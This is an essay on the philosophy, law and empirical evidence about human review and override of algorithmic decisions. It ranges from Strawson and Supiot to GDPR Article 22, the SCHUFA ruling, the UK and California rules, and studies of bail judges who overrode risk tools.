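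P.F. Strawson's essay *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) is about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Determinism differs from mechanism, because a machine can include a random element, but both encourage the thought that people are only objects to manage. Strawson contrasts this objective attitude with the attitudes of people involved with each other, such as gratitude and resentment. He says of someone we regard only objectively that "you cannot reason with him" (quoted in the Open University's course material on the essay).

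We stop resenting people for particular reasons, such as learning that the person who stepped on our foot slipped or is two years old. Determinism doesn't give us either reason, because it doesn't imply that everything people do is an accident or that everyone has the understanding of a small child. Neither does the claim that the mind is a machine. An official who learned that brains compute would learn nothing from this about whether a claimant understands his questions or can explain why she moved.

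Philosophers disagree about how the rest of Strawson's argument works. *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* describes one common interpretation, that people psychologically cannot give these attitudes up altogether. That wouldn't justify the attitudes, because people might be unable to give up something unfair. On another interpretation, nobody can use ideas that come from the practice of holding people responsible to challenge that practice as a whole. The comparison with ordinary excuses seems stronger than either, because critics would have to say what about being a machine would excuse a person.

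Strawson's argument is compatible with the office sometimes using a score. The Open University gives the example of a politician who rations medical treatment by age and has to set aside the usual attitudes towards some of the people affected. Rationing by age may be the best available policy. Strawson's argument rules out only the defence that the patients are mechanisms and so have no claim to anything else.

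Compatibilists argue that free will or responsibility can exist even if determinism is true. The legal scholar Stephen Morse, whom Hodgson criticises, thinks people are responsible because they have a general capacity to grasp good reasons and be guided by them. They have this capacity even when they aren't using it, just as an English speaker still knows English when she is silent. A brain that works entirely by physical laws could have this capacity.

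Hodgson objects that people who accept determinism can explain why it is useful to punish only those who choose to break the law, but not why it is fair. He worries that governments would then feel free to detain people who seem dangerous but have done nothing wrong. A compatibilist can answer that fairness requires giving people a chance to avoid punishment through their own choices. They have that chance if choosing differently would have led to different treatment, whatever caused their choice. The claimant has it if the office stops her payment for lying, but not if it stops her payment for having moved three times, so she can object to the latter without relying on a theory of free will.

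She also has a claim because the decision is about her. She is the one who may lose her flat, whatever her brain consists of. Residents can similarly demand a say over the council's rules because they have to live under them. But being subject to a decision isn't enough. A being also needs interests to have a claim to consideration, and probably needs to be able to form a view to have a claim to a vote. The contractor's decision to retrain the fraud model affects the model, but nothing can go well or badly for it. A dog has interests but can't take part in a debate about them. Mechanism is a theory about how people come to have interests and the ability to form views, and it doesn't deny that they have both.

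### Testing the grounds for overriding

If the human mind is a machine, the argument from accuracy still holds almost unchanged. An official who has the fire brigade's report would be right to override a model that lacks it, even if he were a second copy of the same software. But we would lose any guarantee that people will always be able to correct machines. Whether they can would depend, in each case, on the official, the model and the information each of them has.

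If the human mind is a machine, this weakens the appeal to human judgement more than the other grounds for overruling algorithmic decisions. An official who exercises judgement would be a machine that does so, and the claim that machines can only calculate would be false or at least misleading. This is a problem for Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who thinks AI systems are inherently unfit to judge because they rely on correlations. The official's brain also has to get from physical signals to reasons somehow. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could be right about existing systems, but he would have to show what they lack that brains have.

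Someone who values judgement can still say that officials are better at it for now. Weizenbaum's view survives as well.

If the mind is a machine, the effect on dignity depends on where dignity is supposed to come from. Kant thought it came from our ability to govern ourselves by reason, which required a freedom that nothing in the chain of natural causes could have. Mechanism threatens that account. It also weakens Susienka's claim that AI systems can't bear the moral weight of a decision, because if humans are machines and can be self-conscious and vulnerable, perhaps other machines could be too. Her claim would then hold only for systems that lack those features.

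Other versions of dignity are less vulnerable to the claim that the mind is a machine. The French legal scholar Supiot, in *Governance by numbers in the modern day*, describes equal human dignity as a truth that the law lays down, whatever the biological differences between people. He thinks Western law rests on principles like this, which nobody can demonstrate. If he is right, a discovery about brains can't refute equal dignity, because nobody inferred it from facts about brains. And if the mind is a machine, that is true of everyone, so it gives no reason to rank people without the further claim that better machines matter more.

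The democratic ground survives best, because it concerns people's equal standing and not their superior abilities. Even if residents are machines and software might one day predict their votes perfectly, elections would still matter, because a prediction that residents would approve the fraud model isn't their approval. Someone who has voted for the same party for fifty years is very predictable, but nobody thinks that officials may fill in her ballot paper. Hodgson could argue that free choices are never fully predictable, but the democratic ground doesn't depend on that.

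Manipulation is more worrying. Harari suggests that if people lack free will, others could control their desires through drugs, genetic engineering or direct brain stimulation. An election controlled this way would confer no democratic authority. But that is a reason to stop the manipulator, and we would have the same reason if the mind were not a machine and the manipulation still worked.

### Supiot on programmable people

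Supiot (2017) thinks that picturing people as machines has already done harm. In *Governance by Numbers*, he argues that governments and firms have stopped trying to govern by just laws and now aim at measurable objectives. He finds the same ambition in Soviet planning and in Taylorism, the management of factory work by measuring and timing each task. According to the Collège de France's summary of the book, *Governance by the numbers* (2020), treating human beings as programmable computers undermines the rule of law and brings back something like feudalism. When the law no longer protects everyone equally, people have to pledge allegiance to someone stronger.

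This might happen in the benefits office if managers told each official to stop 200 payments a month and renewed contracts only for those who succeeded. The council's rules would still entitle honest claimants to an allowance, but an official who wanted to keep his job would put his manager's demands ahead of the rules. Claimants would learn that it helps to know someone in the office, and everybody would come to depend on particular people, even though the target was meant to make the office impersonal.

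The summary of Supiot's book states that human beings can't be programmed. If this means that people find ways around the targets others set for them, it is often true, and it is a good objection to running an office by targets. But it doesn't count against mechanism, which is a claim about how minds work. A mind could be a machine without being one that a manager knows how to program. Even a manager who knew how might have no right to do it, because programming somebody means imposing your goals on her.

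Supiot's historical example also concerns the use of calculation, in the eighteenth-century debate over whether to make smallpox inoculation compulsory. Compulsory inoculation would have saved many lives but killed some of those inoculated. Supiot credits the mathematician d'Alembert with showing that calculations from imperfect data couldn't resolve such a problem. That is a reason to be careful with data whether or not the human mind is a machine.

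Supiot also borrows the philosopher Georges Canguilhem's idea that a society, unlike a body, has no built-in standard of health. A doctor doesn't need to ask what a body is for, but the members of a society have to find an idea of justice to aim at. A mechanist can accept this too, since people would still have to choose their goals even if we could describe how they do it.

Supiot could still be right that believing the mind is a machine makes officials more willing to treat people as programmable. That would be a reason to teach the theory carefully, but it would not show that the theory is false. Hodgson's worry about human rights does not show that determinism is false either, and he seems to recognise this, because he asks lawyers only to leave the question open.

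### Assessing AI judges by their output

If people are machines that can judge, then other machines could in principle judge too. In *Chief Justice Robots*, the law professor Volokh (2019) argues that we should decide whether to use them by what they produce. Like Turing, he doesn't think it matters what goes on inside. He is sceptical of demands that an AI judge explain its real reasons, because human judges often can't explain theirs either.

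Volokh proposes a blind competition. A program and perhaps ten average human judges would each write opinions on the same ten cases, and a panel of experts who didn't know who wrote them would assess how well each opinion persuaded them that the result was right. The program would pass if it did at least as well as the average person it might replace. Those who value compassion could ask the panel to look for compassionate decisions too, and Volokh doesn't think it should matter that the program feels nothing.

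Volokh expects programs to start by drafting opinions for judges to approve. If judges consistently adopted the drafts, the programs could be allowed to decide cases. He compares this to a law firm that checks a junior lawyer's work for years and then makes her a partner.

A skilful writer can persuade people of things that aren't true. Suppose eight of ten experts accept a program's opinion in favour of a claimant, and eight of another ten accept its opinion against her. We then know that the program writes well, but not that it can identify who should win. Coan and Surden (2025) warn that convincing legal text from an AI system can hide many choices about values and policy. Volokh replies that human evaluators, with all the same weaknesses, have to choose human judges too. That is fair as long as the program is about as persuasive as a human judge. If it is far more persuasive, its success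 with the panel is weaker evidence that it is right. Showing each expert the best opinions on both sides would help.

Volokh would assess fact-finding differently, and the question about our claimant is mainly factual. How well anyone writes about her claim doesn't affect whether she had a fire.

Although Volokh focuses on results, he thinks a program that passes the test should still need special constitutional authorisation before it can be a judge, and that such a big change ought to have the support of a supermajority. He also suggests that an all-human council could review the most controversial decisions. The public would therefore decide whether to give the program the job, and could keep a power to overrule it.

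Kieffaber (2026), in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, makes a narrower argument, aimed at textualists, who think judges should apply the words of a law as written. He imagines a new democracy in 2030 with human legislators and courts that use a language model, Judge.AI, which by then interprets texts far better than a typical federal judge. He thinks textualists have to welcome this. They have good reason to if interpreting texts is all they want from a judge. But the imagined country has chosen its system, so the example doesn't show that a court could introduce Judge.AI without asking anyone.

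### Present systems and possible minds

Mechanism, the view that human minds are machines, doesn't imply that all machines have minds. A thermostat is a machine, and hardly anyone thinks it has a mind. It is no more obvious that the fraud model has a mind than that a spreadsheet does.

Language models are harder to assess. They can talk about fear or regret, but they learned from text by people who had those feelings, so their words are poor evidence that they feel either. Harari wrote in 2016 that computers had made no progress towards consciousness. McCay thinks Harari should have taken the possibility of conscious AI more seriously, because someone who believes that people are conscious algorithms needs a reason to deny that other complex algorithms could be conscious. Mechanism makes conscious AI harder to dismiss, but it doesn't show whether any existing system is conscious.

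Volokh briefly considers AI judges so sophisticated that people start to think they have rights, such as a right not to be deleted. If a system did have interests, its owners might owe it some consideration before switching it off. It might even appear in court as a defendant, which was Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's condition for accepting robot judges. But having rights wouldn't entitle it to decide other people's cases, just as having rights doesn't entitle an ordinary person to set bail.

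## Legal rights to human decision or review

A claimant who wants a person to reconsider her case needs a legal right to that review, because an office is free to ignore an argument about dignity. France created an early version of such a right in its data-protection law of January 1978. The law barred courts from basing any assessment of someone's behaviour on an automated profile of that person. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision.

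The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), a think tank, traces the European Union's current rule to this French law through a 1995 directive. Authorities rarely enforced the directive's version, but cases became more common after the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in 2018. The right to a human decision, whose justification Huq questioned, is in Article 22 of the GDPR.

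### Article 22 step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, the Oxford law professor Adams-Prassl (2025) mentions two of the legislators' aims: protecting people's ability to influence decisions about them, and preventing decision-makers from abdicating responsibility.

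Article 22 applies only if someone has made a decision. Stopping a payment is clearly a decision, but a fraud score could be seen as mere information. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this problem in December 2023, in what *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes as the court's first case on Article 22. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the decision was the bank's. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it hadn't decided anything, while the bank could say that it didn't know how the score worked.

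The decision also has to be "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data-protection authorities, said in its 2018 guidance that human involvement counts only if it is meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies automated results without influencing them doesn't count, so an office can't claim that a person decided just because an official signed the letter.

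This is a problem for anyone persuaded by Raz's argument for deference. Suppose an official follows the model unless it has clearly made a mistake, because he knows it is right more often than he is. He is drawing strongly on its score. The better his reasons for deferring, the more likely a court is to conclude that no human made the decision. SCHUFA concerned a score from a separate company, and the court didn't say exactly how much reliance is too much. But an office would be safer if it gave officials evidence that the model lacks, such as the fire brigade's report, and recorded what they did with it.

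The effect on the person must also be serious. The GDPR's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Losing a housing allowance to which the law entitles you is plainly a legal effect. Other cases are less clear. In a 2023 article, Adams-Prassl and his colleagues ask what should happen when software ranks job applicants and a recruiter looks at all of them but pays less attention to the bottom 10%.

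Even a serious and fully automated decision is lawful if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Consent would be a doubtful basis in the benefits office, because a tenant who needs rent money can't freely refuse. But a parliament could authorise the fraud model to stop payments by itself, provided it also laid down suitable safeguards. The GDPR's introductory text lists monitoring for fraud and tax evasion among the purposes for which legislators may authorise such decisions.

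Those safeguards depend on which exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. When legislation authorises the decision, Article 22 requires only "suitable measures". The introductory text adds that these should include human intervention and an explanation in every case, but it guides interpretation and doesn't create binding duties by itself. A benefits claimant may therefore have a weaker guarantee of reaching a person than a bank customer who is refused a credit card, even though the customer can try another bank.

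Lawyers have also disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that people have to invoke or a ban that applies automatically. The difference matters most to people who don't know that software decided their case. In SCHUFA the court called the article a prohibition in principle, which people don't need to invoke individually. Adams-Prassl thinks the judgment has, if anything, added to the confusion, and finds that national authorities and courts contradict each other even on what counts as a solely automated decision.

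In La Quadrature du Net, a 2020 case about automated analysis of phone and internet traffic data, the same court required a human check at an earlier stage. Because such analysis always has some margin of error, the court held that a person must re-examine each positive result before the authorities take any measure against the individual. This is close to the council's idea of having an official talk to each claimant before the software stops her money, although the court's reason was accuracy rather than respect.

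### Rights to an explanation

The GDPR also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. The Court of Justice explained what this means in its February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough if the customer couldn't understand it.

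The court suggested that an agency might explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation Pamuk criticises. The ruling is more useful against secrecy, because a company that claims a trade secret has to give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A contractor therefore can't withhold information from them just by saying that its model is confidential.

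But this right is tied to decisions covered by Article 22. If an official is meaningfully involved, the office may avoid both the ban and the duty to explain. The EU's AI Act of 2024 partly fills this gap by giving people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in certain important decisions, including those a person made with the system's help.

The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to grant or revoke essential benefits. Developers must design these systems so that people can interpret the results, disregard them and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Adams-Prassl (2026), in *Regulating AI at Work*, criticises the Act as product-safety legislation that doesn't give individuals meaningful rights. The right to an explanation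 is a partial exception, but it doesn't let a claimant force anyone to change the decision.

Most of this isn't in force yet. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendments did not change Article 22. In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed clarifying that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead.

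### The United Kingdom's new default

The UK kept its own copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. *Rethinking creative fairness under the UK’s new automated decision-making rules* explains that the new rules cover significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling.

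Organisations may now automate most of these decisions without relying on an exception. They must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive information, such as health records. In practice, the rules differ less from EU law for a public benefits office than for a private company, because an EU country could already authorise automated fraud checks by statute.

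Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, points out that in data-protection law, human review can determine whether a decision counts as solely automated and can also be a legally required safeguard. The timing of the review matters to the claimant. If an official talks to her before the office stops her money, she can pay the rent while he checks her story, but if she has to request a review afterwards, she may already be in arrears.

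Reviewing cases only on request takes much less staff time. If only 60 of the 300 claimants the model flags each month ask for a half-hour review, the office needs 30 hours instead of 150. But some of the other 240 will be honest claimants who didn't understand the letter or had given up on the office. Huq argued against a right to a human decision on the grounds that appeals favour the educated and the persistent, but that is an equally good argument for reviewing cases before the harm occurs.

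### Sentencing in Wisconsin and dismissal in California

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so people must rely on constitutional rights or on laws about particular decisions. Eric Loomis challenged his sentence on constitutional grounds after a Wisconsin judge mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, the court risk tool, when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check how his scores were calculated because the method was secret, and that the use of a score based on group statistics had denied him an individualized sentence.

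In State v. Loomis (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence and ruled that judges may consider COMPAS risk scores as long as the score doesn't determine the sentence and the judge gives independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that it relies on group data, and that studies suggest it might rate too many minority defendants as high risk.

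The court was relying on the judge to correct for the tool's defects. A warning gives little help with this, because a judge who learns that a score may be too high still doesn't know how much to lower it. A judge could also easily meet the demand for independent reasons by following the score and writing separate reasons, much as the bail judges in Chomanski's evidence did with the prosecutor's recommendation.

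California has passed a narrower law, Senate Bill 947, which forbids employers to rely solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone (text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947*, 2026). The governor approved it on 30 September 2026, and it will apply from 1 July 2027. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office said in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) that it would be the first such law in the country.

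An employer may still rely "primarily" on a system if the employer directs a person to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the decision, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. Otherwise, the employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on a system, that a human reviewed the decision, and whom to contact for more information.

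The corroboration rule has a serious weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data the system used. If a warehouse worker's scanner breaks and the software records two idle hours, the reviewer could read the same log and confirm the dismissal. The statute also lists colleagues' reviews and witness interviews as possible evidence but doesn't require the reviewer to consult either.

Employees can ask for a description of their own data, but the law gives them no right to a hearing or an appeal. The digests in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that earlier versions would have given workers a copy of the last 12 months of data and let them sue for damages. The final version leaves enforcement to the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. It does make violations easier to prove, because once there is evidence that an employer used a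 system to make the decision, the employer must show that it complied or didn't primarily rely on the system.

The law covers both public and private employers. A California benefits office therefore couldn't let software dismiss its officials, but the statute wouldn't prevent it from letting software stop a claimant's rent assistance.

### People who only sign

All of these laws depend on telling a real human decision from a fake one. In *Strange Loops*, Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019) distinguish whether a person is in the loop from whether one appears to be. They count someone as in the loop only if that person has meaningful influence over particular cases, so the engineers who built the system don't qualify.

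A system can look more automated or more human than it is. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the first case faux automation, as when a delivery robot seems to steer itself but a remote driver controls it. They call the second skeuomorphic humanity, after the skeuomorph, a design feature that imitates an older object. The second case is the dangerous one for the benefits office. The office imitates an older way of deciding by sending the claimant a letter with an official's name at the bottom, although the software made the decision and the official couldn't have changed it.

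She might then use her only reply to appeal to the official's sympathy instead of correcting the data. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think this kind of confusion deprives people of a meaningful opportunity to contest decisions. It also misleads the public. A council that sees signatures on every letter may believe officials are still judging each case, and so never debate whether it wants full automation.

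Officials can end up approving decisions without really reviewing them, even if nobody intends it. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, cites a warning that people often approve automated decisions because they lack the time, context or skills to do anything else. If the benefits office gives an official a seven-and-a-half-hour day to check 300 claims, he has 90 seconds for each. If his screen shows a score of 0.83 but not the addresses and deposits behind it, an extra hour wouldn't help much. And if only his manager can restart a payment, he may have to sign even when he is certain the model is wrong.

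Zuiderveen Borgesius adds that officials may follow the computer to reduce their own responsibility. He concludes that many risks of discrimination are similar for fully and partly automated decisions. But Article 22 treats the two very differently, which gives organisations a reason to add a person even when that person doesn't improve the decision.

A regulator can't detect this from a job description, but might be able to from the office's records. Suppose the scores are well calibrated and the claims that the model stops have an average score of 0.9. About 30 of every 300 people whose claims it stops are then honest. If the official confirms all 300 decisions every month, his review isn't finding them. He may still be conscientious, since some honest people have no documents, but the office should have to explain why a supposedly meaningful review never changes a decision.

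One possible solution is to reserve officials' time for the cases in which the model is least certain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines a version of this under UK law, in which the software withholds uncertain predictions and a person decides without them. Models are often less certain about groups that are poorly represented in their data. Human decisions could therefore burden members of those groups, who would wait longer and depend more on which official they got. This could amount to unlawful discrimination. Sargeant and colleagues think it is legally safer to show officials every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, though they don't claim to know whether this leads to better decisions.

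### Adams-Prassl's case against a general right

In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adams-Prassl examines the purposes of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to stop protecting human decisions as such and to give people other ways to shape and contest automated ones.

Adams-Prassl gives some of the reasons in a 2025 outline. He argues that research on how people work with machines doesn't support a general ban on automated decisions, even if we accept the EU legislators' own aims. He cites the "MABA-MABA trap", which Crootof and two co-authors named after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". The trap is to assume that a person and a machine working together will have the strengths of both, when they may have the weaknesses. He also thinks that a single rule for credit, healthcare,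 public services and jobs will be too vague for some of them and too detailed for others.

His alternatives place people at other points in the process. People placed "before the loop" help to shape the system that will affect them. *Regulating AI at Work* gives the example of BT, a telecommunications company that consulted its repair workers when it designed software to allocate their jobs. BT got the savings it hoped for, and the workers kept some say over their schedules.

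After the loop, Adams-Prassl would let individuals challenge a result. They could demand written reasons, discuss the facts with someone who has authority, obtain a human review, and have the decision corrected if the facts or reasons were wrong. Above the loop, the organisation would assess the whole system every year, consult the workers' representatives and publish the findings.

In a 2023 article, Adams-Prassl and his colleagues defend keeping an outright ban on automation for one decision, the termination of someone's employment. They argue that dismissal is uniquely harmful, that employment law already has to identify the moment when it happens, and that the exceptions in Article 22 leave the legality of automated dismissal unclear. Managers are also more likely to look at each protected decision properly if the list is short. Similarly, under the EU's 2024 directive on platform work,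 only a human being may suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through a digital platform, such as a delivery rider. Countries must write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The algorithmic boss*, 43 million workers gain new rights.

Authorities barely enforced the right for its first few decades, which partly explains its poor record, so "failed on all counts" is probably too harsh. The general wording of Article 22 also allowed the court in SCHUFA to apply it to credit agencies that had said they didn't decide anything. A list of specific bans would have helped the loan applicant only if legislators had thought of credit scores in advance.

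Adams-Prassl's reviews after the loop could fail for the same reasons as the present right, since 90 seconds per case is too little time for a useful review, whether before or after the decision. His proposals before and above the loop are a bigger improvement, because they could help claimants who never appeal. A yearly assessment might show that the fraud model mostly flags families who have had to leave their homes. But it could come 11 months too late for a family that has lost its rent money, so it can't replace a review of the individual case.

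Stopping a housing allowance seems to meet his main tests for an outright ban, because a family can lose its home and the decision happens at an identifiable moment. But the number of cases makes a ban difficult to apply. Few employers dismiss 300 people a month, and if the council requires a person to make that many decisions without paying for the time, staff will sign them without considering each one.

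## What happens when officials overrule individual decisions

A benefits official who has enough time to review a case may still fail to improve the decision. He may notice that a family had an innocent reason for moving, but he may also believe a convincing lie. To find out which happens more often, researchers have to compare many overrides with what people did afterwards. Much of the evidence comes from American courts, where many judges see risk scores and records show who later misses a hearing or gets arrested again.

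### The outcomes nobody sees

Researchers can use bail records to find out whether a released defendant came back to court, but they never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The benefits office has the same problem when it stops a claim and nobody investigates further. It can solve this more easily than a court can, by thoroughly investigating a random sample of the claims it stopped.

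*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) uses the outcomes of defendants whom judges released to estimate how similar jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In its simulation of New York City, a model that chose whom to jail could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court, the only risk that bail judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

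Defendants who look similar on paper may differ in ways that only the judge noticed. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also compared strict judges with lenient ones, who saw similar defendants because cases went to whoever was on duty. Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the stricter ones jailed an extra 13 defendants in every 100 and reduced crime by 18.7%. Jailing the same number of extra defendants in order of the model's predicted risk would have reduced crime by 32.9%. This comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released, because it relies on defendants whom the lenient judges did release.

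The study is good evidence that judges working alone rank defendants badly. It can't show what happens when a judge rejects a model's advice, because none of these judges saw the model's predictions.

### Judges who overrode a bail tool

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who received algorithmic advice. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The city's tool added up points for facts such as a defendant's age and past arrests, then recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

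A judge may override a tool because she is more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake about the defendant. To account for differences in leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 85 of every 100 defendants, they asked how the 85 with the lowest risk scores would have behaved.

Some of those 85 were in jail, so the researchers had to estimate what they would have done if released. Suppose that among the defendants they release, judges who release 80% see 15.7% miss court or get arrested, and judges who release 90% see 15.2%. If the trend continues, a judge who released everyone would see 14.7%. This estimate covers all defendants, including those whom other judges jailed. It is reasonable because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random. Angelova and colleagues repeated this estimate for groups of defendants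 below different risk scores.

They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate. About 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The judges' discretion raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. The journal version repeats the 90% finding.

Their figures also allow a rough estimate for the people in jail. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those missed court or were arrested again. If the rate for all defendants would have been 14.7%, the rate for the jailed 17% would have been:

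$$\frac{14.7 - 0.83 \times 15.9}{0.17} \approx 9\%$$

The judges therefore seem to have jailed people who were on average safer than those they released. But the 9% figure is imprecise, because it depends on the 14.7%, which has a standard error of one percentage point. A one-point change in the 14.7% moves the 9% by about six points.

The 90% finding is more robust, but it also depends on the estimates for jailed defendants. When Angelova and colleagues extended the trend only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption least favourable to the tool about everyone beyond that point, they still found that at least 87% of judges did worse than the tool. Without the trend, the data would be compatible with any share from 0% to 98%.

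The setting matters even more for the benefits office. These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, a video call that generally lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. The study is therefore strong evidence against overriding a tool after reading much the same file as it used, but much weaker evidence about overrides by an official who has talked to a claimant for half an hour and seen her fire report.

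### The judges who did better than the tool

The remaining 10% of judges beat the tool, seemingly because they made better use of facts it ignored. They didn't override it less often than the other judges. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances when setting bail, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after a case in which another defendant was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but years of experience made no detectable difference.

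The benefits office might want to let only its best officials override the model, but it is hard to identify them. Skill does seem to last, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. But even with an average of about 610 cases per judge, Angelova and colleagues considered most of their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to rely on.

Suppose an official is right in 55 of 100 overrides. His true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 65%, so he might do no better than chance, and monthly rankings of officials would mostly reward luck. The office might have only 15 cases from which to judge whether he treats immigrants fairly. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, shows that standard audits of small groups often report bias that is really noise, and proposes tests that account for group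 size.

### When judges have other aims

An override that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores when they sentenced people for nonviolent felonies, so that low-risk offenders could avoid prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that the scores influenced judges, with defendants just below the cut-off for a lenient recommendation getting sentences about 23% shorter than those just above it. But judges still sent more than half of the people with that recommendation to prison or jail.

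To measure the effect on crime, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants who were eligible for the tool with those who weren't, before and after its introduction. This avoids guessing what each prisoner would have done if free, though it assumes the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and the overall use of prison and jail for nonviolent offenders didn't change.

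Part of the explanation is that judges continued the courts' tradition of leniency toward young people, who seem less to blame. Age is one of the best predictors of crime, so young defendants got high risk scores. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of going to prison or jail would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. In the published version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the tool strictly would have put fewer people in prison but lengthened young people's sentences.

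An auditor who counted only reoffending would record those lenient sentences as errors. For this reason, Stevenson and Doleac think earlier research, including the New York study, may have overestimated how often judges predict badly.

Their objection is stronger for sentencing than for bail, since a sentence is supposed to reflect blame as well as risk. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, and the results were similar across defendants' ages, races and charges. A benefits official who keeps paying a family with a newborn, even though he thinks they probably cheated, is more like the Virginia judges. His decision reflects a priority rather than a bad prediction. The council may not share that priority, and it can find out about it only if he records it.

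### Advice that protects judges from blame

A score and a recommendation can have different effects, even when the recommendation follows directly from the score. Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 the state began recommending that judges not require money for the release of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges already saw the risk levels before then, and the method for calculating them stayed the same.

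In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) found that the new advice increased lenient decisions by about 50%, using high-risk defendants, who got no such recommendation, as a comparison group. Another version of her paper reports an increase of 30% to 40% for borderline cases. She measured judges' decisions, not what defendants did next, so the gap in bail records doesn't affect this result, but the result also can't show whether the extra leniency was wise.

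Albright thinks the recommendation gave judges some protection from blame, because a judge who followed it could share the blame with the legislature that designed it if a defendant committed a violent crime. The results fit this explanation, but judges might also have learned what the legislature wanted and felt that they should respect it. The difference matters for democratic authority, because a judge who defers to a legislature's policy has a better reason for following the recommendation than one who is protecting her career.

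The benefits office could have the same problem if its screen showed "stop payment" instead of "0.83". An official who restarted a payment could be blamed personally if the claimant was cheating, but nobody would blame him for following the model and leaving an honest family without rent money. To get real reviews, the council also has to examine some of the cases in which he agreed with the model.

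Judges also apply the same advice unevenly. In Kentucky, Black defendants benefited less from the recommendations than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow them. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial gaps across Virginia as a whole, but did find one in the courts that responded most to the scores. A defendant's wealth can also matter. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants. Adding a risk estimate lowered the probability of prison or jail from 59.5% to 44.4% for affluent defendants, but raised it from 45.8% to 61.2% for relatively poor defendants.

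### A field trial in Wisconsin

The bail studies so far compare judges or periods that might differ in ways the researchers didn't measure. To avoid this, Imai, Jiang and colleagues ran a field trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which they randomly chose the cases where the judge would receive a risk report (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2023). To deal with the missing outcomes, they estimated how many defendants belonged to hidden groups, such as people who would commit a new crime only if the judge released them. The risk report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or defendants' behaviour.

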